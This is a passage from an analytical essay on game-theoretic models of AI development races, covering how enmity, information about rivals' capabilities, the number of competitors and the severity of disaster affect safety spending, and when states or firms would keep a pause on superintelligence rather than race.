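|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87% | 67% |

The risk under public information stops rising once enmity reaches 1. Above that point, the formula Δ/e no longer applies because it would imply negative safety for the laggard. Even if the laggard takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety of Δ and still win, however high the enmity.

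Armstrong and colleagues emphasized the top half of this table, where the teams are safest if they know nothing. They called this an information hazard, a danger created by knowledge itself. But knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own can also lower the risk, as it does from 56% to 42% at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 4, complete ignorance is slightly more dangerous than private knowledge and much more dangerous than public knowledge.

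Secrecy helps more when capability matters more than cutting corners. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% when both capabilities are public. Under secrecy, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks if their capabilities are close.

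### More competitors

In the version without information, safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that wins one race in five suffers from its own carelessness less often than a team that wins one in two. With a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. If all capabilities are public, the risk rises from 67% to 83%, because the two best teams out of five are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race.

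Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because it is very unlikely that all five are weak. If their capabilities then became public, the risk would rise to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They see a case for splitting teams only in very specific situations, when the new teams could also be kept ignorant of each other's capabilities.

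More recent models support the general warning about crowded races. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and the danger rises.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that want a commercial prize and are not hostile to each other. They choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and slower development gives safety research more time. In the model, two companies use 11% of their computing power to make AI more capable, three use 50%, and four or five use 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

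Gan took the 75% from a scenario by another research group, so the increase is more informative than the levels. The calculation also assumes that adding a company adds no danger if all the companies keep the same pace. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, adding companies can make each one slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates. Under either assumption, many competing developers are more dangerous than two, even if none is hostile.

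### When luck can decide the race

In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Two teams that know they are exactly equal will abandon all precautions at any enmity above zero, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. This result is extreme, and Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their conclusions were conditional on holding up in more realistic models.

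*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the contest between two states. If one state's score is ahead by d, its odds of winning are e^(md) to 1, where m measures how decisive a lead is. Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the original one, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

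For two states that know they are equally capable, a small cut of ε in safety now raises the chance of winning by only mε/4. Balancing gain against cost as before gives a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, the states take complete precautions if m is 2, a third of them if m is 6, and a tenth if m is 20. So even bitter enemies may be careful if they are equally capable and cutting safety only slightly improves their chance of winning.

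In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a state that is far behind learns that racing is hopeless, instead of taking risks in the belief that it might catch up. This undermines the claim that openness is dangerous. When states don't know even their own capability, the race is at least as safe as when each privately knows its own, but no government could deliberately arrange that.

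In Gan's model of companies, the risk also depends on how important an early arrival is to winning. With three companies, halving that importance lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This shows how a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the main danger of a missile build-up was war, whereas the model describes accidents with the technology itself.

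They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more dangerous as it became more decisive. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to conceal their work, and the United States went ahead with its first nuclear test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany and the United States also went to war during this period, so it is unclear from this case whether the shrinking uncertainty or the rising enmity made the Americans less cautious.

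Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Information in risky technology races* that leading AI companies regularly published capabilities results while still investing significantly in safety. They see this as evidence against the original prediction about public information. It fits a race in which luck matters, but it would also fit companies with low enmity or with customers who pay for safer products.

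Knowing a rival's capability is also different from being able to copy it. Gan considers companies that publish every discovery about capabilities immediately. None can get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry. They develop AI as slowly as they would under a common rule, with a catastrophe risk of 6%. Gan warns that real publications are late and incomplete. They would also reach foreign rivals, which the calculation leaves out. A hostile government would probably consider this the main objection.

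### Does the result survive different assumptions?

In the original model, each team chooses its safety once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can watch each other may also respond by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any time, and find that restraint is harder to maintain when the firms can hide their progress. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. So openness can make a race safer when firms can keep adjusting their speed, even though it might make a one-time choice more dangerous.

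Timing also complicates the effect of a large lead. In the original model, a bigger gap between leader and laggard always makes the winner more careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A wide lead may therefore push a very hostile laggard to take more risk.

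Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each additional unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption. In practice, the first precautions may slow a team only slightly and the last ones a great deal. Suppose that a team's score is c − s² instead of c − s. For teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the equilibrium safety becomes √(µ/(2en)), so hostility still reduces safety, but less sharply. With two teams and a µ of 1, the risk at an enmity of 1 is still 50%. At an enmity of 4, it is 75% instead of 87.5%, because even bitter enemies take the precautions that barely slow them down. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 29% instead of zero, because fairly friendly rivals still skip the precautions that would slow them most.

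The cost of safety may also depend on developers' resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the danger. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources are most likely to lower the danger when there are few firms, since each can then afford more safety work alongside capabilities work.

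Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the loser might also run dangerous tests, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety. If both states' precautions count equally, each state's own precautions affect the outcome less, and each is tempted to rely on the other's. In the case without information, with an enmity of 1, a µ of 1 and no luck, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The risk of disaster rises to 75%, the same as if enmity had doubled and only the winner's precautions mattered.

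The payoffs only rank the outcomes and compare the distances between them, so a payoff of zero for a disaster does not mean that the disaster is mild. An enmity of 1 means that a disaster is no worse for the team than losing. Suppose that a company gains nothing if its rival wins, and that its loss from a disaster would be L times the value of the prize. Its enmity is then 1/(1 + L). If L is 1, enmity falls to 0.5 and two teams without information take complete precautions. If L is 9, enmity falls to 0.1, and the risk under public information is about 10% instead of 67%. This is why models in which disaster is far worse than defeat usually predict more caution.

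The risk is harder to remove when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, it is still 39% even at an enmity of 0.1. A team that took every precaution would lose to weaker teams that took fewer, so each team keeps racing partly to stop a more reckless one from winning. If luck matters enough to the outcome, this problem also disappears, because a careful team still has a reasonable chance of winning.

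How much worse a developer considers a disaster than defeat depends on whose losses it counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, as they seem to mind casualties more in war. Under this assumption, disasters are less likely in races between democracies. A democracy racing an autocracy will take fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival.

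The difference between companies and states may be larger, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a state counts its citizens' lives among its possible losses, and so values its own safe victory at 1, its enemy's at −4 and a disaster at −99. It would hate to lose, but its enmity is only 5/100, or 0.05, because losing is 5 points worse than winning and a disaster is 100 points worse. To reach an enmity of 1, it would have to think life under its rival's AI would be as bad as the disaster.

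## When does self-interest favour pausing, and when racing?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which someone always builds the AI and each team chooses only how carefully to do it. Two governments could instead agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to control it. Whether a selfish government would keep such an agreement depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both sides pause, both build, it builds alone, or its rival builds alone.

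### Two ways to rank the outcomes

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks the outcomes in this order:

build alone > both pause > both build > rival builds alone.

In a stag hunt, the first two change places:

both pause > build alone > both build > rival builds alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, building is the best response whatever the rival does, so an agreement to pause collapses unless something deters cheating. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. In this game, the best response is to do the same as the rival, so mutual pausing and mutual building are both Nash equilibria.

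*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from a rival that has none. A country gains 1 if it builds alone, loses 1 if both build and loses 2 if only its rival builds, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt. A country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, so it prefers that nobody strikes. But if the other side is going to strike, striking back at once reduces the country's loss from 5 to 4.

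### How much risk turns one game into the other?

The essay applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. A state gets W if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, L if its rival does, and D if the winner loses control, which happens with probability q. If neither state builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

A state that builds alone gets (1 − q)W + qD on average. D is negative, so this is worse than a mutual pause when q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W. The game therefore switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at

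q = W/(W + |D|).

Suppose W is 1, L is −1 and D is −9, so a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The switch between racing and pausing then comes at a risk of 10%. The table shows a state's average payoff below and above that level.

| Outcome | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
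| Rival builds alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the risk of disaster is 5%, each state would break an agreement to gain 0.5. At 20%, a state would lose 1 by building alone, so it would rather keep the agreement. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a risk of 1% would be enough to make keeping the agreement the better choice.

The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nobody could deter a race unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Under the formula, that is true only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good. The essay cites Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. To apply the formula to either man, we would also need to know how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

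L, the state's payoff if its rival wins, does not appear in the formula. However terrible a rival's victory would be, it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because no rival wins if both sides pause. But L does affect how a state responds to a rival that builds. Joining the race then raises the state's average payoff by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever q, the risk of disaster, is below 100%. In this model, the rival's AI is as dangerous as the state's own, so staying out gives up the chance of winning without making a disaster less likely.

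A state must therefore judge how likely its rival is to pause. At a risk of 20%, pausing raises its payoff by 1 if the rival pauses and lowers it by 0.8 if the rival builds, so it should pause if it is at least 44% sure the rival will pause. At a risk of 12%, just past the switch, it would need to be 81% sure. If L were −5 instead of −1, it would need to be 71% sure even at a risk of 20%. The fear of losing therefore raises the amount of trust an agreement requires, but doesn't rule one out.

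The result also depends on what the state expects if nobody builds. For a leader who hopes that superintelligence will greatly extend life, as in Bostrom's example, the switch comes only at a risk of 97%. If a state also expects to benefit from its rival's AI, it may not want even a mutual pause. With L at 0 instead of −1, both states would rather race than pause at any risk below about 5%, so a treaty would fail even if they trusted each other completely.

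### If someone still wins after a pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause only delays superintelligence. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds it, and does so safely. A state that pauses therefore gives up only some of its chance of winning. If it races instead and wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster.

The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, which we can call g, runs from 0 to 1. A state values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − g. C is the cost of a disaster relative to the value of winning safely. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much the result depends on capability. If both states make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ) to 1.

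Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds by exp(b), where b = (1 − s)/σ and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, here 0.85. When σ is 0.1 and the states are equally capable, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It is better off pausing beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ g(1 − exp(−b))ℓ/(1 − s) − 1,

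and beside a racing rival if

C ≥ sg(exp(b) − 1)ℓ/(1 − s) − 1.

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, where g is 1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between the two thresholds, the states are in the world of trust, a stag hunt in which each does whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, they are in safe harmony, where a state pauses even if its rival races, because it may still win and then build its AI safely. If losing is less severe, with g at 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

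These figures look less arbitrary when expressed as enmity, which in this model is g/(1 + C). Equal rivals can sustain a pause if their enmity is below about 0.39, and each will pause whatever the other does if their enmity is below about 0.10. These thresholds hold whether g is 1 or 0.7. A state that counts its citizens' lives and has an enmity of 0.05 would pause whatever its rival did. A company that considers a disaster only twice as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.5 and would race.

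When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome, subversion, becomes possible. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. The table compares the case of equal rivals with one where the leader is 0.2 ahead, enough to win 88% of the time if both pause or both race. In both columns, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

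| Cost of disaster, relative to winning | Equal rivals | Leader 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Harmony |
| 10 | Harmony | Harmony |

A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause possible without trust. At a cost of 5, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. But at a cost of 2.5, the same lead rules out a mutual pause that equal rivals could have kept.

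Roussel and colleagues find that a higher σ, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, favours pausing. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals to about 0.8 and 2.2. But one of the two states always wins in their model, so σ does not really capture the possibility that superintelligence will never arrive. It works like luck in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, where states also take fewer risks if a small advantage matters less.

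The 15% risk is another weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked AI researchers about the danger of advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. If racing added a 5% risk instead, a state whose rival paused would pause only if a disaster were at least about 2.9 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival raced, the threshold would be 5.2 times, which is lower than with a 15% risk because in the model a smaller risk also brings a smaller gain in speed.

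### When quick profits break the agreement

Abraham and colleagues at RAND assume that AGI will certainly arrive and that one of two countries will get it first. The first country receives A and the second receives B. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, where x is below one half. Cooperation is stable if

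(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 1.8. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each would rather keep the baseline pace as long as the other does.

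Racing is always the best response to a rival that races, as in the essay's model. The rival has already imposed the whole cost c on both countries, so accelerating too adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would weaken this result.

In a longer version of the model, countries choose their pace in each round and earn something from their AI before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and c is 3. In a single round, a country would be 1.2 worse off if it broke the agreement. But it would accelerate anyway if moving faster also earned it more than about 0.13 extra per round, because 0.13 per round adds up to about 1.2 over an average of nine rounds. If AGI were more imminent, with a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the country would break the agreement only if the extra earnings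 exceeded 1.2 per round.

If AGI is still far off and faster development earns more money, commercial pressure could undo an agreement even between countries that consider the danger greater than the prize. If slower development earns more, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products, a distant AGI makes cooperation easier. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This threat works best when mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. It also requires each country to be able to see when its rival has cheated.

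Repeated play can make a rivalry worse, as it does in another RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misalignment and misuse.

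### The selfish case against racing

Katzke and Futerman call a stag hunt a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. Their description of the game implies that a state that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0, although these two payoffs are swapped in their table. A state would then do better to show restraint if it were more than 11% sure that its rival would do the same. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work.

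One argument is that a state needs less certainty about its rival when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race. That is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. If a state that held back while its rival raced got −80 instead of 0, it would need to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back too, even though mutual restraint would still be worth 10 and a mutual race 1. People who want to race usually believe that being left behind would be that bad.

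Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival's superintelligence could outweigh the danger of losing control. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and a 20% chance of seeing China build one if it holds back. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, a selfish government would build, because building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, the same government would hold back.

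In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show that racing would be a mistake even given the beliefs of people who favour it. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states pause, 2 if both race and 0 if it pauses while the other races. They then change these payoffs in three steps.

First, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving alignment would not prevent a deliberate seizure of power or a war to stop a rival's project. Racing would also leave less time for alignment research. If AI developed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaced it. Tests for dangerous behaviour would be of little use if competition kept a developer from stopping when a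 system failed them.

Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination. A slightly better AI might not defeat a slightly worse one, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Finally, they raise the value of a mutual pause from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. The payoffs now have the same ranking as in a stag hunt.

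The last step is the least secure because it assumes that the states obtain the benefits of cooperation, when the difficulty is whether they can cooperate at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so we can't use them to calculate how much trust a pause would require.

They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025, they argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and companies were still publishing many of their models. A state that races because it assumes its rival will may therefore start the race it feared. Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish developer.

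### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner argues for racing in *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, though he does not deny that superintelligence is dangerous. He expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. For comparison, he cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let a state destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used.

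He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" partly because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also understand what it could gain by getting there first. If both concerns grow in proportion, enmity stays the same, and the choice between racing and pausing doesn't change in Roussel and colleagues' model. This is a good reply to anyone who expects fear of AI alone to produce restraint. It is less convincing if a disaster would kill everyone, because a government's estimate of that loss is likely to grow faster than its estimate of the value of beating its rival.

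His second reason is that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. If a few months' lead is decisive, a state that discovers cheating may not have time to respond. Ash makes a related point about deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but he thinks building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act, so the loser would have no chance to retaliate.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would make the United States safer, because with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to work on alignment, which it could not do with a two-month lead. This agrees with the models by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader has room to be careful. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer that is behind may race to exploit the leader's caution. Aschenbrenner also warned that American laboratories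 were so poorly protected that China could steal their methods and match them. In that case, spending more on development would not secure the lead unless the laboratories also protected their secrets.

### Could a pause be verified?

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A promise alone gives little of that confidence, even in a stag hunt. In the essay's model at a 20% risk, a state that secretly plans to build gets −1 if its rival pauses and −1.8 if its rival builds, so even that state has a reason to promise a pause.

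This limits what diplomacy can achieve by itself. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

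Inspections could make a pause stable even where trust would fail. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that a state caught building in secret loses its head start because its rival begins building too. Cheating is then worth 0.5 if nobody notices and −0.45 if the rival notices in time, so a chance of timely detection above about 53% is enough to deter it. If a breakout took only weeks, as Aschenbrenner fears, the chance of detecting it in time might be far lower.

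Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They think a treaty covering all AI would fail because civilian and military systems look too similar, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell them apart would learn military secrets. A treaty limited to superintelligence would avoid much of this problem. But they concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Neither the essay's model nor Roussel and colleagues' includes inspections, so the stable pauses in these models show only that states might want to keep an agreement, not that they could check whether others were keeping it.

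### What if only one side is afraid?

These models also assume that both states agree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 20% and China puts it at 5%, with the same payoffs as before. China would prefer to build whether or not the United States does. The United States would prefer a mutual pause, but if it knows China's view, it will build too. By its own estimate, it then expects −1.8 rather than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause. One state that doubts the danger is enough to start the race, and inspections would detect that it was building but not prevent it.

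Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that concern is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risks later that year. This shows that many people and governments worry about AI, but not that they consider disaster several times worse than defeat. The opinion polls cited in the essay are also largely American, although a mutual pause requires convincing both governments. Roussel and colleagues mention that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks, and sensibly add that outsiders cannot easily tell what he meant.

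If persuasion fails, one state can try to change the other's payoffs. In the example, China expects to gain 0.5 by building while the United States pauses, so any penalty above 0.5 would make it prefer to pause too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. He also warns that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The essay's model leaves out this difficulty because it gives both states the same payoff from a pause. A pause that preserved the American lead would be worth less to China, so a larger penalty would be needed to keep China in the agreement.

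## Does caution still pay if a rival may cause the disaster anyway?

A selfish developer gains from caution only if it makes a disaster less likely. For the state in the earlier example that counts only its own citizens' lives, a disaster would cost $4,420 trillion. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster and holding back lowers it to 15%, holding back saves the state $221 trillion on average. If the risk is 20% whatever the state does, holding back saves nothing, however costly the disaster would be.

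The risk may stay the same because a rival builds the system instead. Suppose a developer's own AI would cause a disaster with probability q. If the developer holds back, its rival goes ahead with probability h, and the rival's AI would cause a disaster with probability z. Holding back then lowers the risk by

q − hz.

If q and z are both 20%, holding back removes all of the risk when the rival would also hold back, a quarter of it when the rival is 75% likely to go ahead, and none of it when the rival is certain to go ahead. The benefit also depends on the rival's precautions. If the rival is certain to go ahead, holding back halves the risk when the rival's AI carries a 10% risk, but increases it when the rival's AI carries a 30% risk.

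### How the loss cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the case in which the rival is certain to go ahead and is exactly as dangerous. Two states play a preemption game, in which each chooses when to act and gains by acting before the other. Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it works safely, and D each state's loss in a disaster. The state that deploys second receives a share S of the value. On average, the two states get

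first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state deciding whether to go first subtracts one line from the other, so the loss cancels. It prefers to go first whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π),

and D has no effect on the decision.

Suppose deploying an AGI lowers a state's payoff by 1, the AGI works safely 80% of the time, the winner takes everything and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 20. A state then prefers to go first whenever the AGI is worth more than 1.25. If it is worth 5, going first yields an average of −1 and going second −4. Both states would get 0 if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 1 than 4. If a disaster lowered each state's payoff by 200 instead, going first would yield −37 and going second −40, so the advantage of going first would still be 3.

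Deploying is better than having no AGI only if V is above 6.25 when the harm from a disaster is 20, or above 51.25 when it is 200. Tan calls the values between 1.25 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI did not exist. A worse disaster makes the region larger without making either state more careful.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue as long as its own weapons deter the enemy. Restraint is then worth about 0, while an attack risks the full loss, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI game, restraint doesn't provide this protection because the rival deploys anyway.

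### What if the rival might hold back?

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival deploys with probability h, holding back in the example yields −4h instead of −4. Going first still yields −1, so a state should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 25% likely to deploy. If the loss from a disaster is 200, going first yields −37 and holding back yields −40h, so the threshold rises to 92.5%. For a loss of 2,000, it is 99.25%. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore restrains a selfish state unless its rival is almost certain to deploy.

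Tan explains that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result because they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan considers a race already under way. The assumption is most plausible in the last days of a close race, when both states have a system ready, and much less plausible years earlier. Tan also assumes that an AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, so a state that persuaded its rival to deploy a year later would reduce the danger to both. The payoff comparison leaves this out because it fixes the date of deployment.

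Inspections could change the result by showing that the rival isn't ready. Tan accepts that a state that knew this could stop worrying about being second and wait until the AGI was worth the risk. But once both states were close to deployment, the same inspections might lead a state that saw its rival about to finish to rush to launch an unsafe system first.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction is too pessimistic if the accident frightens both governments. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 200, each state would hold back if the accident led it to put the chance of its rival deploying at 90% instead of 100%.

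The size of the disaster also matters if the states differ in how careful they are. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 20, and a state believes that its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time but its rival's only 70%. Going first is then worth an extra 20 × 0.1 = 2, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, both hurry, and a greater fear of disaster makes both hurry more. A state that believed its rival's AGI would be safe 90% of the time would instead wait until its own was worth 3.75, but enemies seldom have that much confidence in each other's safety.

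One remedy is to add a loss that falls only on the state that deploys, since such a loss does not cancel out. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment would make each state as cautious as a planner who counted both states' losses. Tan concedes that no one could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, so the penalty would work better against disasters that people survive. Sharing the AGI's value would also weaken the motive to deploy first. In the example, the loser would have to receive 44% of it. Either remedy would need an authority that both states obeyed.

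### When the leader controls the danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other's actions. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from zero up to a maximum speed. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. The danger depends only on the more capable of the two AIs. There is no danger while that AI is at or below the safety threshold, but above it a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits.

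For example, suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and that the yearly hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year, but there is no danger.

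If that hazard is below 5%, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. For the firms, the benefit of extra growth outweighs the danger, so they would race even if each could trust the other completely.

Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are equilibria. The firms would earn more by slowing down together, but slowing down alone is profitable only if the other firm will also slow down once it catches up. Otherwise, the leader gives up its lead for a brief period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the rival never slows down. A leader that keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up, then races again, loses only about 1.5% of the value of its future profits, but that is enough to make racing from the start the better choice. The problem resembles the stag hunt between states considering a pause.

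If the hazard is greater than 10%, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader does better by slowing down even against a rival that never does. A leader on the threshold that slows to the safe pace gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth, half of what it would gain from a year at full speed. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows down. Slowing down helps because the laggard can't create any danger until it overtakes. In Tan's result, by contrast, holding back cannot prevent the disaster even for a moment.

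The laggard keeps racing even when the leader is careful. Slowing down would not make the laggard safer, because the danger comes from the leader's AI. It would also delay the profits from catching up and make the leader less willing to wait. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader slows down, the laggard catches up, and both then keep to the safe pace.

However, even great danger may not restrain the firms if they are already far above the threshold. Pausing would leave them exposed until safety research catches up, so they may prefer to keep racing. Self-interest is therefore most useful as a restraint before they get that far. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is, but real rivals may disagree about this.

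### When rivals cannot see each other slow down

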